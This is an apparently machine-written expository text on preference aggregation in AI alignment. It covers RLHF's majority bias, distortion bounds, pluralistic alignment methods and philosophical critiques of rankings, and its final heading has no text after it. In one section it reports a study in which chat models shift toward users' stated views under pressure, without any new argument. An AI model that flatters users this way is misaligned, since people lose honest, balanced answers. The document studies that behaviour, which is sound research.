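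Suppose the example also includes a near-copy of each answer, and one copy recommends removal in slightly stricter and clearer terms than the original. Both groups prefer this copy, Group B because it is stricter and Group A because it cares a great deal about clarity. The reward model still scores it below the original, because the copy is less permissive and the model gives no weight to clarity. The model's fit depends mostly on the large differences that the groups dispute, and correcting this one small mistake would worsen the fit on the other comparisons by more than it improved the fit on this one.

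A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, found the same failure for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with limits on the size of their parameters. They also found a way to prevent it for weighted sums. If the compared answers differ equally often and by the same amount in every direction, no disputed feature can dominate the fit, and the model respects unanimity under some further technical assumptions. Such a dataset is idealised, but the result suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing comparisons differently.

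Changing the rule also works. Ge and colleagues adapt Copeland's rule to choose only among rankings that a weighted sum can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. They need the second condition because, as they prove, no rule for weighted sums can guarantee unanimity if it uses only which side has the majority. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a practical algorithm that still violates unanimity and majority preferences, but less often than the standard fit.

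Large groups of raters are seldom unanimous, so the failure will rarely take this exact form. It matters in practice because a dispute over one feature can distort how the model handles another feature that people agree on.

### How much benefit can be lost?

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Because each comparison counts the same however much is at stake for the person making it, the reward model learns to score information about the grant low. This saves the majority a little reading but may deprive low-income students of their chance to afford college.

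*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how far a training method can fall short of the highest possible average utility. Each person is given a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. Distortion is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2.5 means people may get only 40% of the benefit they could have had.

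They assume that people choose by their own Bradley-Terry model, with a number η for how reliably they pick the answer they prefer. At η = 5, someone who gets the full benefit from one answer and nothing from another picks the better one 99.3% of the time. Much of the analysis depends on the quantity

D = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below D, which is about 2.5 at η = 5. Suppose 9% of users are targets of the post and get a utility of 1 from one particular response and 0 from any other. The remaining 91% get 0 from that response and 0.04 from any other. The targeted users nearly always choose that response and the others choose it slightly less than half the time, so it wins about half its comparisons. Comparisons between the other responses are also even. The data therefore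 can't distinguish the response that helps the targeted users, even though its average utility is about 0.09 and that of each alternative is less than 0.04.

Borda count, and therefore RLHF without the penalty for moving away from the original model, has a distortion of at most D squared, or about 6.4 at η = 5. For large η, its distortion is at least about η, which is twice the unavoidable amount. With the penalty, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in η. This can happen when raters mostly compare answers that the original model almost never gives. The reward model then fits those comparisons well but may misorder the remaining answers, and the penalty keeps the language model choosing among those remaining answers. If the developers also select the pairs of answers unevenly, the distortion can be arbitrarily large even at a fixed η.

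These bounds describe worst cases, so deployed models may lose less. They also assume that the highest average utility is the right goal. Members of Groups A and B could reasonably object that a platform shouldn't settle a question of equal standing or self-government by adding up benefits.

### Methods that skip the reward model

A single scale of scores can't represent a majority cycle like the one in the previous section, where each option beat one other by 53 to 51. A voting rule called maximal lotteries can represent it by giving each option a probability. The rule sets these probabilities so that if we draw one option using them and another using any rival set, the average margin between the two options never favours the rival. In that cycle, each option gets a probability of one third.

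Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models. Developers train a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then train the language model so that its answers do as well as possible against those of any competing policy. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion never exceeds D, with or without a limit on how much training may change the model. No method can guarantee lower distortion when each person makes only one comparison.

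Even so, the method does nothing for the 49 members of Group B. Halpern and colleagues explain that when one option beats every other in a majority vote, the maximal lottery gives it a probability of 1. Leaving the post up beats both alternatives by 51 to 49, so the moderator would leave up every such post. A maximal lottery mixes options when majorities form a cycle, which two exactly opposed groups never do. If the groups are equal in size, any set of probabilities is a maximal lottery, so the rule does not determine which one to use.

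In practice, developers also add a penalty to Nash learning for moving away from the original model, which makes the result less one-sided. With two answers, even starting odds and a penalty weight of 0.01, Nash learning reaches odds of 2.7 to 1 in favour of the majority's answer. RLHF with the same penalty weight, which corresponds to a tilt strength of 100, reaches 55 to 1. The results differ because the two methods measure an advantage in different units. As the penalty weight approaches zero, the probability of the majority's answer approaches 1 under both methods.

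### Which failures belong to aggregation itself?

Some aggregation rules don't give everything to the majority. Under random dictatorship, the system picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences, so the moderator would have a 51% chance of leaving the post up and a 49% chance of removing it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez et al., 2026) shows that when utilities are weighted sums of features, nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences under this rule, and that the rule follows everyone's preferences when they are identical. Under the Borda count, and therefore under RLHF, raters can sometimes gain by misreporting.

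A drawback of random dictatorship for a moderator is that two identical posts may receive opposite treatment. It would also never choose the label, since nobody ranks that first. But it shows that whether 51% of people get their way every time depends on the rule and on how hard developers optimise. Developers can make the result less lopsided by lowering the tilt strength, and they can see how divided people are by keeping individual judgments instead of replacing them with majority labels.

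Several of the other failures also have remedies within aggregation. Near-copies change the result under the Borda count, but an exact copy makes no difference to a maximal lottery. Unanimity fails because developers fit a limited set of scores to an uneven set of comparisons, but a different rule or better-chosen comparisons can restore it. The confusion between indifference and opposition comes from asking each person only one question.

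Measuring how much people care is harder. If someone's choices become less consistent when less is at stake, repeated comparisons could in principle reveal the strength of their preferences. Halpern and colleagues mention a rater's response time as another possible clue. But convinced members of Groups A and B would answer quickly and consistently, and their answers would give no common unit for comparing what each side stands to lose.

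Any rule that satisfies Neutral Reversal and favours no option in advance would leave a 50 to 50 split unresolved, even with perfect data. And whenever the platform must take a single action on a post, at least one group will not get its first choice. Collecting reasons instead of rankings would not avoid this second problem unless the reasons changed someone's mind, because the platform would still have to make a single decision.

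## Can an AI system keep opposed groups separate?

Developers can keep the views of Group A and Group B separate by training several reward models, or by training one system to answer different people differently, rather than merging everyone's judgments into one set of scores. These methods belong to pluralistic alignment, the attempt to design AI systems that reflect several legitimate sets of values instead of one average.

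### Three targets for a pluralistic system

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a system could be pluralistic. The first is Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window, the range of opinions the public considers acceptable. An Overton-pluralistic system gives all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. If a user asked what a platform should do with the harmful but lawful post, the system would set out the case for leaving it up, for labelling it and for removing it. Somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and if they decide badly, the system will present weak positions as equal to strong ones.

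Steerable pluralism means that a system faithfully adopts a perspective that someone specifies. A member of Group B could ask how the post looks to someone who puts dignity and safety first. Developers must decide which perspectives to allow, and specifying a perspective with a broad group label can produce a stereotype of the group's members.

Under distributional pluralism, a system gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. With 51 people in Group A and 49 in Group B, it would recommend leaving the post up about 510 times in 1,000. This is useful for simulating a survey, but developers must choose the population, and the system will repeat a harmful opinion as often as that population holds it. Sorensen and colleagues report early evidence that standard alignment training makes models' answers match a population's less closely.

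Researchers have since worked on all three targets. For the Overton target, the Modular Pluralism system combined a general language model with models of particular communities, and needed another model to summarise their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to present several perspectives by itself. For steering, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists tools including personalised reward models and Group Preference Optimization. For the distributional target, it lists two benchmarks that compare a model's answers with opinion surveys.

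### Several reward models instead of one

The most direct method is to sort raters into groups and train a reward model for each. Developers usually sort raters by demographics or by patterns in their choices, according to a survey of alignment methods by Halpern and colleagues. One reward model would then give its highest score to leaving the post up, and another to removing it. However, real raters aren't already labeled A or B, and people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. A small group may also supply too few comparisons to train on.

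Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, avoid sorting people at all. They train an ensemble, which is a small set of reward models with weights that add up to 1. For any two answers, the total weight of the reward models that score the first one higher should equal the share of raters who prefer it. The calibration error measures how far an ensemble is from this:

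average over pairs of (weight favouring y over z − share of raters preferring y to z)²

Two reward models, one with Group A's ranking and a weight of 0.51 and the other with Group B's ranking and a weight of 0.49, have a combined error of zero. A single reward model with Group A's ranking is off by 0.49 on every share, so its squared error is about 0.24.

A small ensemble can come close for a population of any size. If developers could copy the rankings of *k* randomly chosen people, the expected error would be at most 1/(4*k*), so 25 reward models would bring it down to 0.01 or less. Developers can't observe whole rankings, so Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one model at a time. The first reward model fits the fraction of raters who chose each answer, not just the majority's choice, and each later model fits the ensemble's remaining error. After each addition, they readjust all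 the weights.

They tested this on four datasets with between 3,217 and 263,256 pairs of answers. Human raters had judged the answers in three of the datasets, and the fourth used model-based scores instead. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four reward models had a lower calibration error than any single reward model could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six models. The comparison slightly favors the ensemble because it treats a single reward model as fully backing one answer, even though the Bradley-Terry formula can turn a small gap in scores into a prediction of 51%. The ensemble's main advantage is that developers can train a separate language model on each of its coherent points of view.

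These points of view need not belong to any real group. In the earlier population with ten people for each possible ranking, every comparison is tied, so an ensemble of just Group A's and Group B's rankings, weighted equally, fits perfectly. A developer who looked at the ensemble would see two opposed groups that don't exist. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same pairwise shares, and they aim only to find one that fits.

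Developers can also drop reward models that disagree unusually often with the population, with a provably limited loss of calibration. This is meant to keep out extreme views, but it can also exclude a reasonable minority view, because the test measures only how unusual a view is. If Group A has 90 members and Group B has 10, a reward model with Group B's ranking disagrees with a randomly chosen person 90% of the time, while one with Group A's ranking does so 10% of the time. A cut-off at five times the lowest possible rate would remove Group B's view, and the calibration error would rise only to 0.01.

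### Giving each group a share of the outcomes

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, start from a near-tie like the one between Groups A and B. They want an option's probability to follow the share of people who rank it first. Random dictatorship does this exactly, but it needs people's first choices, which pairwise shares don't reveal. Their method instead uses an upper limit on the share who could rank each option first, which is the option's lowest share of support against any other option. If only 49% of people prefer removing the post to leaving it up, at most 49% can rank removal first. The system then chooses each option with probability proportional to its limit.

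When the only options are to leave the post up or remove it, the probabilities are 51% and 49%. If labelling the post is a third option, the limits are 51% for leaving it up and 49% for each of the others. Dividing these by their total of 149% gives probabilities of about 34%, 33% and 33%. The moderator would label about a third of such posts even though nobody ranks labelling first, because the pairwise shares are also consistent with many people ranking it first.

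Group B could also gain by misreporting its ranking. If its members all pretended to rank the label last, the probability of removal would rise from 33% to 49% and the label would never win. Kim and colleagues prove a limit on such gains, and in this case no false ranking could raise that probability above 49%.

In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional method gave every film a probability of at least 49% of its share of first choices, while RLHF gave some people's first choices no chance. However, RLHF's recommendations beat a random film in 78% of comparisons, against 60% for the proportional method. Developers can adjust a setting to move between the two, but no rule can guarantee every group some share and also always choose an option that wins every majority vote. The same trade-off appeared when the researchers trained a language model on questions about favourite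 colours. The trade-off was much weaker on ordinary prompts, where another AI model had to classify which group each response suited.

### Giving each group its own answer

A chat assistant can give different users different answers, or vary the probability of each answer by user. Suppose there are two equally large groups, and each user gets a benefit of 1 from their group's preferred answer and 0 from the other. Any policy that treats all users alike, including one that picks answers at random, produces an average benefit of one half. If each user's group is known, a policy can produce an average of 1 by giving each user the answer their group prefers.

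*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an algorithm, GLHF, that keeps a separate set of answer probabilities for each group. It needs a list of groups (which may overlap), each user's memberships, and one comparison per user. When a user arrives, the algorithm mixes the probabilities of all her groups and presents her with two answers to compare. It then shifts her groups' probabilities towards the answer she picks, and gives more weight to any group whose own probabilities would have done better than the mixture. The final policy averages the policies from all rounds.

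With enough data, every group gets the limit on distortion, or lost benefit, that Nash learning guarantees only for the population as a whole. The limit falls towards 1, meaning no loss, for a group whose members nearly all share a favourite answer, if the system is allowed to move far enough from its starting behaviour to give that answer. Groups A and B fit this description well.

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The six overlapping groups included everyone together and groups defined by age, coffee expertise and gender. The algorithm received one simulated comparison per person, and the researchers measured the benefit using other people's ratings. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08 for GLHF and 1.28 for Nash learning. Even handing out coffees at random produced less distortion than Nash learning, at 1.12. In a second test, Claude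 Haiku 4.5 rated six explanations of why the sky is blue while playing sixteen personas, and distortion in the worst-off group was 1.07 for GLHF and 1.36 for Nash learning.

Both tests are small, and the researchers chose the coffee groups partly by judgment after seeing some of the data. Coffee is also a very easy case, since nobody has to drink what somebody else prefers.

### Does the system represent a view or just agree with the user?

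Suppose an assistant tells every member of Group A that the post should stay up and every member of Group B that it should come down. Across all users, its answers match the population's 51 to 49 split, yet no user hears the other side. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that research on pluralistic alignment overlooks this possibility. They think it is likely because RLHF tends to make models sycophantic, meaning they agree with the user even when a truthful or balanced answer would not.

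To test for this, the researchers wrote 198 short conversations, 33 in each of six areas: health, finance, civic questions, personal relationships, work, and disputed factual claims. In each conversation, the user asks for guidance while stating a view. Whatever the model replies, the user then insists on a stronger version of that view or expresses displeasure, without new evidence or argument. Three annotators from outside the research team coded the replies.

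The researchers' Pluralistic Repair Score is the average of S × G × R over the turns in which the user applies pressure. S is 1 if the reply presents its view as one among several, and G is 1 if it names an opposing view or contrary evidence. Otherwise they are 0. R is 1 if the model holds its position with reasons or changes it for new reasons, 0.5 if reasons and pressure both play a part, and 0 if the model gives in to pressure alone. A 0 on any of the three therefore gives the reply a score of 0.

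| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (198 conversations) | GPT-4o (100 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that moved towards the user's view | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Share of changes with a principled basis | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| Share of changes that gave in to pressure | 49.1% | 62.3% |
| Average Pluralistic Repair Score | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Claude's average was highest for disputed factual claims, at 0.34, and lowest for personal relationships, at 0.14. Its average for civic questions, the closest match to the moderation dispute, was 0.24.

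This small study tested two general-purpose models that are no longer current and were not built with the methods in this section. Its design also lowers the scores. The user never offers a new reason, so the models have few chances to change their minds on principle, and the annotators counted ambiguous changes as giving in. In a third of the conversations the user's original claim was broadly correct, so moving towards it was not always a mistake. The best evidence of sycophancy is how often both models changed position without hearing anything new. Vishwarupe and colleagues add that people may disagree about what counts as a principled reason, so the score depends on someone's standards.

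The objection affects the three targets differently. An assistant that tells each user only their own side fails the Overton target, because Sorensen and colleagues require all the reasonable answers to each question. It can still meet the distributional target perfectly, and it can meet the steerable target if users ask for their own side's view, which makes faithful steering hard to tell from flattery. A developer who checks only the overall distribution of answers would miss the problem. To find it, the developer would also need to test what the assistant tells individual users when they push back.

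### One post, one decision

Giving each group a separate answer doesn't help when the moderator has to act on a post that everyone can see. A platform could hide the post from Group B and show it to Group A, which would be enough if the harm came only from Group B reading it. But Group B also cares about equal standing, and hiding an attack from its targets doesn't stop everyone else from reading it.

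*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a method that keeps people's views separate until a final vote. Developers first learn a few reward components that many people share, then model each person's views as a weighting of those components. These personal reward models form a jury. A language model proposes several decisions, each juror ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. When values change, developers collect a few comparisons from new people and fit only their weights.

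Freedman tried this with simulated jurors from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, after setting by hand how much the jurors from each century cared about values like equality, authority and purity. Juries from a single century elected the same answer under all four voting rules in seven cases out of nine, while mixed juries did so in one case out of three. When the mixed jury considered a question about gender equality, plurality and instant runoff most often elected the sixteenth-century favourite, while the Borda count and Copeland's rule most often elected the twentieth-century one. The test is only a proof of concept, but the choice of rule also mattered for Groups A and B. The advantage over RLHF is that people can inspect the ballots and argue about the rule.

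Randomising would give Group B some of the decisions. But if the moderator leaves each post up with a probability of 51%, an author who posts the same attack three times has an 88% chance that at least one copy survives. The platform could make one random decision for each text, but authors could get another by changing a few words. If it made one random decision for the whole policy, one group would get its way on every post. Sorensen and colleagues accept that randomness is undesirable when a system's behaviour needs tight control. Halpern and colleagues warn that matching the population may be inappropriate on highly contested issues, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. A moderator can't stay neutral by refusing to decide, because that leaves the post up, which is what Group A wants.

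Taking turns removes the randomness. The platform could apply Group A's rule for 51 weeks in every 100 and Group B's rule for the rest. Authors would then save their attacks for Group A's weeks, and the platform would still have to decide whether those posts could stay up afterwards. It makes more sense for the groups to take turns across different questions. For example, Group A might decide how to treat insults aimed at politicians, and Group B how to treat attacks on private users. Both groups could gain if each cared more about the question it controlled, but their rankings don't show whether they do.

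Local rules are the most promising of these replies. Suppose the 100 users belong to two communities of 50, one with 41 people from Group A and nine from Group B, the other with 10 from Group A and 40 from Group B. If each community follows its own majority, 81 people get their first choice instead of 51. The remaining 19 are still outvoted, and the gain depends on posts staying in the community where they were written. If Group A's community hosts attacks on members of Group B's community, separate rules only turn the dispute into one between the two communities. Conitzer and colleagues warn that handling diverse feedback in an ad hoc way could create conflict between groups, or even between the AI systems that represent them.

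A local moderator must also apply its community's values to new posts, and it is hard to tell from its decisions whether it does. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares how language models make decisions for different organisations. It found that in one domain, models had similar accuracy even though they differed greatly in how well their decision process matched the organisation's own. A moderator for Group B's community could likewise judge past posts correctly by reacting to abusive words, and then miss a politely written attack.

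The methods in this section can preserve information that a single average loses, such as how many people hold each view and, when developers record memberships, who those people are. They do not preserve people's reasons. If an independent court took over the decisions, members of Group A who distrust the company might accept removal, while those who value open argument would not. A reward model trained on their earlier choices could not predict which members would accept it.

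## Does a ranking hide why people disagree?

Edelman and colleagues argue against using rankings and utility functions to model what people value. The loss of reasons is only part of their case, which rests on four claims about what preferences leave out.

A ranking of options leaves out people's reasons for ranking them that way. It can't show that a person values honesty because it makes trust possible, or that she looks after her health in order to be there for her children.

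Preferences also mix values with everything else that affects choice, including impulse, habit, social pressure and addiction. Someone who puts career before relationships expresses the same preference whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure. Economists have tried to filter preferences, for example by ignoring choices made under addiction or by asking what people would want with full information. Edelman and colleagues reply that somebody must then decide what counts as full information or as a distorting condition, and can't do so from the preferences themselves.

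Their next claim is about how values relate to one another. Many philosophers think values support one another, as when integrity requires both honesty and courage. A member of Group B might believe that people can speak freely only when they are safe from abuse. Ranking "safety above free speech" misdescribes her view, because she sees safety as partly a condition of free speech.

Finally, we can't distinguish moral progress from arbitrary change by looking only at rankings. When a society that accepted slavery comes to reject it, two options trade places in people's rankings, just as they would if the society moved the other way. A defender could answer that preference theory doesn't imply the change is arbitrary, because the theory includes no judgment about it. But a defender who says this concedes that anyone who wants to call the change progress has to look beyond the rankings.

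All four claims are plausible for a bare ranking of three options. It is harder to show that collecting more or better preferences could not fix the problem, or that a group needs the missing information to make a decision.

### What a person's choices reveal

The problem of habit and pressure is most serious for revealed preference, the method of inferring preferences from choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice and dropping all reference to mental states. His proposal was influential, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed it. Older theories held that people choose what they already prefer. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory starts with choice and treats a preference ordering as only a formal description of it.

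In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", the economist Amartya Sen objected that economists give each person a single preference ordering and expect it to reflect her interests, welfare, idea of what should be done and actual choices. Someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool", he wrote (quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). Suppose a member of Group A belongs to the minority that the post attacks. She would feel better if the platform removed the post, but she believes it should stay up. When she comes across it, she reports it. A system that learned from her clicks would put her in Group B.

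*Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) discusses Sen's suggestion that people could express moral judgments by ranking whole rankings. The user who reports the post could say that she would rather act on Group A's ranking than on the one her clicks reveal. This answers part of the complaint about habit and pressure without an outside judge, because she decides for herself which of her preferences to disown. But it is a lot to ask of her, since three options have six possible rankings, and she could put those six in 720 different orders. Her chosen order still wouldn't record why she prefers one ranking to another.

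Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, went further and argued that we cannot tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Suppose a user would leave the post up if the only alternative were to label it, but would label it if removal were also an option. No single ranking produces both choices. But she may believe that a platform should take the middle course whenever there is one, and labeling is the middle course only when removal is also an option.

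Some of this criticism doesn't apply to newer versions of revealed preference theory. Hédoin (2016), in *Sen’s criticism of revealed preference theory and its ‘neo-samuelsonian critique’*, finds that they still have great difficulty with incomplete preferences and with people who act at more than one level, for instance as individuals and as members of a group.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend the criticism to preferences that people state sincerely. To prefer something can mean being disposed to choose it, liking it more, or judging it better all things considered. In each sense, "prefer" is a thin concept, because it conveys only that one option ranks above another. Health, beauty and humour are thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate. "Degrading" is also thick, because a person who calls a post degrading describes what it does to its target as well as condemning it.

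Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs the results against each other as far as she can, and then chooses. A member of Group B might judge the post by its effects on public debate and on the people it attacks, then weigh the two. Her ranking gives the result of the weighing but omits the separate evaluations. They think that without those evaluations, we are unlikely to predict her view of new options in a way she would endorse.

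### The same rankings can come from different disagreements

Suppose that 21 of Group A's 51 members distrust the company and would side with Group B if an independent court made the decision. A vote counts 51 people for leaving the post up. If the platform knew about the distrust, it could hand the decision to such a court, and support for leaving the post up would fall to 30, with 70 against. In this case, the platform should settle who makes the decision before it asks whether the post should stay up.

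People who share a value can also submit opposite rankings. Both groups might care most about protecting minorities, but one thinks removal protects them, while the other expects moderators to use it against them. For example, moderators might ban people for reclaiming a slur used against them, a failure that Edelman and colleagues warn about in AI moderators. Because the groups disagree about what removal does, the platform could investigate before holding a vote, perhaps by applying the proposed rule to a sample of old posts and checking whose posts it removes. If the vote came first, the larger group would win even if it were wrong about the effects of removal.

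Preference theorists can describe this second case by distinguishing preferences over final outcomes from preferences over actions. If the platform asked people to rank the outcomes, the two groups would agree. So the ranking hides their shared value because the platform asked only about leaving up, labelling and removing. A more careful survey could reveal it.

Groups A and B, as first described, disagree more deeply. They could agree about every effect of removal and still differ over whether a good society is one where people govern themselves through unrestricted argument or one where nobody has to endure attacks on their equal standing. More evidence wouldn't persuade either group that it was wrong, so a platform that understood the disagreement should expect the losing group to want an explanation. It could also look for a procedure both groups consider fair, or for rules that protect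 what each cares about most.

Actual disputes probably mix all of these. People who value free speech may be quicker to believe that removal backfires, and the platform would find it hard to separate their values from their factual beliefs, especially if it only had their rankings.

### People can agree for conflicting reasons

Rankings can hide a disagreement completely when people want the same thing for conflicting reasons. Mongin (2015) calls this spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. He criticizes the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too.

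Mongin gives the example of an international organisation that offers to build a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and technology to end a way of life they consider backward. The rest want it because they expect it to add a little convenience without threatening a way of life they treasure. Everyone prefers to have the bridge, but Mongin argues that this agreement gives the organisation no reason to build it, because the two groups' reasons conflict. The agreement also gives no reason against building the bridge.

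The moderator could face the same problem over labels. Suppose nobody knows whether a warning label would draw readers to a post or put them off. Group A wants lawful posts to reach more people, and Group B wants attacks to reach fewer. Each group gives its preferred result a value of 1, the opposite result a value of 0, and the readership of an unlabelled post a value of 0.5. Group A thinks there is a 70% chance that the label would attract readers, while Group B thinks there is a 70% chance that it would deter them. Both groups then expect a value of 0.7 from labelling, so both prefer it to leaving the post unlabelled. With these values, each group's expected gain from the label is

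(chance that it attracts readers − ½) × (value of more readers − value of fewer readers)

This is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for Group A and −0.2 × −1 = 0.2 for Group B. The products are equal because the groups disagree about the sign of both factors.

If the groups agreed on how likely a label is to attract readers, they could not both gain from labelling. Suppose the platform ran a trial and found a 30% chance that a label attracts readers. Group A's expected value from labelling would fall to 0.3, and its members would prefer the post unlabelled. The original vote would have been unanimous only because at least one group was wrong about what labels do.

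Mongin shows that such cases are common in the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. Whenever two people assign different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, they will agree on infinitely many choices for conflicting reasons. Sharing probability estimates doesn't always remove the difficulty. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) studies people who use a set of possible probabilities instead of a single one, and proves that even when everyone starts from the same set, a version of the Pareto principle can conflict with respecting everyone's tastes.

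One possible remedy is to treat a unanimous preference as binding only if people also agree about which events are likelier and which outcomes are better. Mongin rejects this because people may have private evidence behind their beliefs. Suppose an urn holds 90 black balls and 10 white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer then asks each whether the total number of white balls drawn is likely to be even, meaning zero or two. Someone who drew a black ball will think this 90% likely, and someone who drew a white ball only 10%. If both answer that an even number is unlikely, both must have drawn white balls. The total is then two, which is even, so the observer should reject the judgment they share.

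Mongin also thinks unanimity can be spurious when everybody knows what will happen. Suppose the bridge is certain to destroy the traditional way of life and make poor people's lives more convenient. Cynics want the destruction and dislike the convenience, while sentimentalists want the convenience and regret the destruction. If each group cares more about the effect it likes, both will support the bridge.

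This version of the argument is weaker because nobody has made a mistake, and each group gets a result it prefers on balance. Anyone who thinks society should give people what they want will see no problem. Mongin's objection depends on the further premise that society needs its own reasons for its preferences and can draw them only from its members' reasons. Still, the conflict has practical consequences that nobody could have predicted from the unanimous vote for the bridge. If somebody proposed a ferry that would bring the convenience without the destruction, the sentimentalists would welcome it and the cynics would oppose it.

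### How reasons can produce a ranking

Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, give a formal account of how people get from reasons to rankings. A motivating reason is a statement that may affect a person's preference for the options it is true of, such as "health care is cheap for me". Let M be the set of reasons that motivate her at a given time. She also has a weighing relation, which ranks different combinations of reasons. She finds option x at least as good as option y exactly when

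the reasons in M that are true of x weigh at least as much as the reasons in M that are true of y

In one of their examples, a person gives a weight of 2 to health care being available to everyone and 1 to its being cheap for her. Cheap care for everyone scores 3, expensive care for everyone scores 2, care that is cheap for her but not available to everyone scores 1, and care that is neither scores 0. If she stops thinking about whether everyone has access, expensive care for everyone drops to 0 and falls below the third option, so her ranking changes even though her weights haven't.

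Dietrich and List prove that a weighing relation can account for a person's preferences as M, the set of reasons that motivate her, changes exactly when two conditions hold. She must be indifferent between two options if the same motivating reasons are true of both. And her preference between two options must not change when she becomes motivated by a new reason that is true of neither. Adding up weights is a special case, because the importance of one reason may depend on which others are present.

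The theory makes it possible to say where a disagreement comes from. Suppose four reasons are relevant to the post, and everyone would give them the same weights:

| Reason | Options it is true of | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can still read the post | Leave up, label | 2 |
| The platform passes no judgment on a lawful opinion | Leave up | 1 |
| The platform openly rejects the attack | Label, remove | 2 |
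| The people it attacks won't come across it | Remove | 1 |

If Group A considers only the top two reasons, leaving the post up scores 3, labelling it scores 2 and removing it scores 0. If Group B considers only the bottom two, leaving it up scores 0, labelling it scores 2 and removing it scores 3, so the two groups' rankings are exact opposites. But if both groups considered all four reasons, labelling would score 4 and the other options 3 each, so everyone would rank labelling first.

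Suppose instead that everyone already considers all four reasons but weighs them differently. Going down the table, Group A's weights are 4, 2, 1 and 1, which gives scores of 6 for leaving the post up, 5 for labelling it and 2 for removing it. Group B's weights are 1, 1, 4 and 2, which gives scores of 2, 5 and 6 for the same three options. The groups submit the same opposite rankings as before, but pointing out the other side's reasons would achieve nothing. One group would have to change its weights, and Dietrich and List leave open whether discussion can change them.

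Dietrich and List suggest that a group could combine its members' reasons and weights rather than their rankings, though they don't work out a rule for doing so. The group would also have to decide which reasons to accept. Two users might submit the same ranking, with leaving the post up first, one because he values open argument and the other because he enjoys seeing the minority humiliated. Dietrich and List distinguish motivating reasons, which explain a preference, from normative reasons, which would justify it. Their theory can represent either kind, but it doesn't determine which reasons are good.

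Wolfgang Schwarz calls the theory essentially a rebranded version of multi-attribute utility theory, which scores options by their various attributes, with some added flexibility. If he is right, this helps defenders of preferences as much as their critics, because formal theories of preference can include reasons and cover some of the choices that troubled Sen. In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, Dietrich and List (2016) allow a person to care about properties that depend on the context. Being the middle option could be one such property, which would explain why a user chooses the label only when removal is also available.

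### Do rankings express only tastes?

Defenders of preference aggregation can reply that it was meant to cover values as well as tastes. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the 1950 article that presented his impossibility theorem, Arrow let people rank whole states of society by whatever standards they considered relevant. Someone who believes in equality might rank them by how equal incomes are. Arrow called a person's ranking her tastes if it reflects only her own consumption, and her values if it also reflects her general standards of equity. He thought that markets respond only to tastes, and that values matter most in judging what is best for society. The rankings of Groups A and B are therefore the kind of input he had in mind.

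Economists say much the same about utility. *What Is the General Welfare* points out that the basic concept doesn't restrict what people may seek, whether that is a just society or discrimination against a group they dislike.

Arrow didn't keep strictly to his distinction between tastes and values. He often wrote "tastes" when he meant preferences in general, and he simplified the proof in the article by assuming that people care only about what they themselves consume. But his definition was broad enough to include moral views, so critics are wrong if they mean that preference theory treats every disagreement as a difference in taste.

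Arrow himself denied that a ranking lets anyone tell values from tastes, and the reply does not show otherwise. He said there is no formal difference between a person's dislike of factory smoke on his property and his distaste for "heathenism in Central Africa". Most people would want public policy to consider the first and ignore the second. Arrow agreed that not every preference seems to deserve consideration, but insisted that deciding which ones do is itself a value judgment.

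This is a difficulty for the critics too, because if an AI system is to count people's values but not their habits and passing fads, somebody has to draw the line, and Arrow thought there was no sharp line. For example, the pleasure people take in a neighbour's well-kept lawn is hard to classify as a taste or a value. Edelman and colleagues accept that a system must take a stance, but they want it to concern the form of values rather than their content. One such rule would exclude anything people care about only as a means to something else. Applied strictly, it could exclude free speech for a person who values it only because it helps people find the truth. So a rule about form can still affect which side of a dispute the system considers.

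### Could the options include the reasons?

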